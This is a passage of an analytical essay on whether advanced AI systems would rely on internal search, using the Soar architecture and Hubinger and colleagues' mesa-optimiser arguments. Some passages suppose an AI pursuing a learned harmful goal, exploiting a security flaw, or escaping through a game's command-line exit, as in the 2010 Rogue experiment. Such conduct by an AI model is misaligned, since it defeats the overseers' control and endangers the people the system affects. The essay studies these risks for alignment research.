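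Still, some difficulties would affect a learned search as much as a handwritten one. In both, the number of paths multiplies with every step. The premise would be plausible if something about training favoured programs that don't search, and Hubinger and colleagues discuss reasons why it might or might not.

Their main reason to expect search is that it helps in varied environments. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training has no need to produce a search for it. But if a system faces very many different situations, training has to spread its effort across all of them, while a search can concentrate on the situation at hand. Hubinger and colleagues express this as a simple model in which training favours the value of *x* that maximises

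(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Here *N* is the number of situations, *P* is the total effort available in training, and *x* is the amount of search the finished system does in each situation. Training a system capable of that much search takes effort *f*(*x*). The unit of effort is the bit, and each bit halves the set of remaining candidates.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of run-time search requires 50 bits of training. With ten situations, a system that never searches gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits of help in each one, while a system whose training all goes into search gets 1,000 / 50 = 20. With a hundred situations, the system without search gets 10 bits in each, and the one with search still gets 20. In this example, search helps more when there are more than 50 situations.

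The model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, but Soar's 61 learned rules covered every reachable board of the eight puzzle. The number of separate lessons matters more than the number of situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that *N* is vague and that the model makes many questionable simplifications. Soar's rules depended partly on human help, but the result is still a reason to doubt that variety alone will make training produce search.

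Another reason to expect search is that training tends to favour simple solutions. A general method for finding paths takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze, so training on a single maze could produce a system that can solve any maze. Wentworth relies heavily on this argument and adds that a retargetable search is especially compact because the system can reuse it for every subproblem.

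One reader of his essay replied that current training methods favour small parameter values, which is different from favouring short descriptions. If they favoured short descriptions, the reader argued, it should be possible to shrink a model such as GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, shrinking a model to less than about half its size made performance fall dramatically. Another reader thought the two kinds of simplicity might be nearly equivalent, and the exchange didn't settle the matter. The first reader still came away thinking that an internal search resembling A\* was considerably more likely.

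Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect less search. If training penalises slow answers, it should favour working things out in advance and storing the results. Training also usually improves a model in small steps, and part of a search algorithm may be useless until most of the rest is in place.

The discussion under *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a March 2026 post, also compares training with evolution. Evolution tests random changes over whole lifetimes, so it can reward a mechanism that helps a little in many situations. Training adjusts a network to do better on each example, which may encourage many narrow tricks. Other readers replied that simple mechanisms can add up to something quite different, particularly when a model writes out its reasoning and each step builds on the last.

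*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds when it has trained on "sufficiently similar" tasks and otherwise fails. A task's rarity should then predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. One way to test this is to compare chess with "chmess", a version with slightly different rules. If the theory is right, language models have little general-purpose search.

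The theory is hard to test, though, without a fixed standard for "sufficiently similar". Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many planning problems when researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string. This rules out simple recall of the wording, but a defender of the theory could still say that the training data contained problems with a similar structure.

Developers could add search to an AI system even if training never produced it. They already do this when a program runs a language model many times and compares the results. The argument from Soar therefore can't rule out search in advanced AI generally. At most, it could count against search that training produces without anyone intending it.

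### Search when knowledge runs out

A weaker argument against the search-centred picture applies whether or not Soar failed. Soar searches only when its knowledge doesn't settle a choice, and TacAir-Soar, the largest practical system built on it, rarely compared alternatives. If advanced AI works similarly, most of its competence will lie in stored knowledge, and the search-centred picture overemphasises search.

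The best reply comes from Newell and colleagues, who write that the weak methods take over whenever a system runs out of knowledge before completing the task. This happens in every new problem space, because the system can't yet know much about it. Search also makes learning possible, since chunking can store a solution only after Soar has found one.

Advanced AI would matter most on novel problems, such as making a scientific discovery or getting around a security measure that nobody has defeated before. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a search-based system would adapt to a new situation immediately, while a system of trained habits would need more training.

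The reply shows that search can be essential even in a system that rarely uses it, but not that competence comes *mainly* from search. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, with three options at each. If stored knowledge settles 17 of the steps, search has only 27 plans left to compare, and stored knowledge has supplied almost all the competence. Wentworth's examples suggest that much of that knowledge may also be useful for goals the system has never had.

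But whatever ranks those 27 plans decides which one the system carries out, and that might mean choosing between repairing a security flaw and exploiting it. The search-centred picture combines two separate claims, one about where competence comes from and one about what directs it. Soar's history counts against the first claim but has little bearing on whether a single goal would direct an advanced system. The worry about learned objectives is mostly about what directs the system, so a system that searched very little could still be worrying.

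### Whether R1-Soar stopped being an agent

R1-Soar, the partial rebuild of a commercial program for configuring computers, shows how hard it is to distinguish optimisers from other systems by whether they search. Without learning, it needed 1,731 decisions for one order. After it had learned from that order, it could do the same job in seven decisions with no search. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, R1-Soar was clearly optimising when it searched through possible configurations. In the seven-decision run it looked more like their bottle cap, which a designer has optimised to hold water in but which does no optimising itself. The difference is that R1-Soar learned its shortcuts from its own earlier search instead of getting them from a designer.

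If search is what separates agents from tools, then agency disappears with practice. R1-Soar would have turned from an agent into a tool, and so would a burglar who had to work out how to open a safe on the first night but knew how by the tenth, even though the effect on the safe's owner would be the same.

What the system can do matters more here than what it did on one run. Newell and colleagues designed R1-Soar to rely on knowledge where it could, "dropping back to search whenever the task demanded it". A copy that kept all the learned rules but could no longer create subgoals would handle the familiar order in the same seven steps as the original. On an order that the rules didn't cover, the original would reach an impasse and start searching, while the copy would get stuck.

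Nobody could tell the two versions apart by watching them do the familiar task. This supports Hubinger and colleagues' view that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. It also makes their definition harder to apply, because an examiner who found no search during a run would still have to establish whether the system could start searching.

The ability to search doesn't separate agents from tools. R1-Soar took an order, produced a configuration and stopped, which fits LessWrong's definition of a service whether the run took seven decisions or 1,731. A car's navigation system also searches for a route without being much of an agent. TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots did little searching, but they seem much more like agents than R1-Soar because they pursued other aircraft, reacted to events and accepted new orders.

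Hubinger and colleagues were defining optimisers rather than agents. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to pursue a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Critics have pointed out that a network can learn the wrong behaviour without any explicit search. For example, a small network trained in a game with chests and keys learned to head for the nearest key.

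Search does affect how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimiser to keep pursuing its own objective, because it works out its actions from that objective. A system with only stored rules is more likely to stop or to use an old rule where it doesn't fit. If two systems had learned the same harmful goal and behaved identically in every test, the one that could search would probably be more dangerous.

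### A risk assessment from 2010

A LessWrong contributor attended a Soar workshop in 2010 and wrote in a report, *30th Soar workshop*, that the project was "no more (or less) risky" than research on narrow AI or ordinary software development. The writer was already sceptical that AI research was especially risky and wanted to understand why AI researchers generally thought their experiments were safe. Package managers, which install and update other programs, seemed riskier to the writer than Soar because the economic pressure to make them more capable and complex was harder to control.

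The writer saw no work at the workshop on systems that modified or bootstrapped themselves, and no one seemed to be working on approximations to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable explanation of its experience. Some researchers were already looking at how to make AI predictable enough to follow military rules of engagement. Soar's learning was also weak on realistic tasks. The writer thought a smart graduate student could spend a year adjusting a learning agent for a version of the video game Mario and still get a lower score than a handwritten program.

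The writer had connected Soar to Rogue, a dungeon game with a command that leaves the game for the computer's command line. A sufficiently clever program could in principle use it to escape, so the writer gave informal reasons, without claiming they were proof, for thinking the work was safe. People rarely accomplish difficult things by accident, and neither the writer nor the program was close to being able to create a self-improving AI. The program's mistakes also stayed within narrow limits. It might crash or walk in a straight line, but the writer would have been astonished if it had pressed the key for the command line. Finally, arguments about runaway improvement depend on feedback, and this program did no learning or programming that could improve its own abilities.

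One reader asked about the few researchers working directly on very general systems. The writer replied that everything is somewhat dangerous and relative risk matters more, and was more worried about large social forces such as advertising and nationalism. Another reader doubted that anything as exhaustive as AIXI could operate in the real world. A third thought that stupid machines were the ones that killed people, citing road deaths.

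The assessment was reasonable for the Soar of 2010, but it was based on how capable and predictable the program was and whether it could improve itself, not on whether it searched. Those reasons would not apply to a much stronger system that wrote and ran its own code, even if that system never compared two plans.

A reader who had studied Soar 18 years earlier called it an exotic programming language and said that its military sponsors wanted easier-to-use AI more than smarter AI. That description leaves out the architecture's ability to create subgoals and learn without a programmer's instructions. But to the extent that it is right, both the risk and the success of a Soar program depend on what someone has written in it, which would make Soar's record an even less direct test of what search can do.
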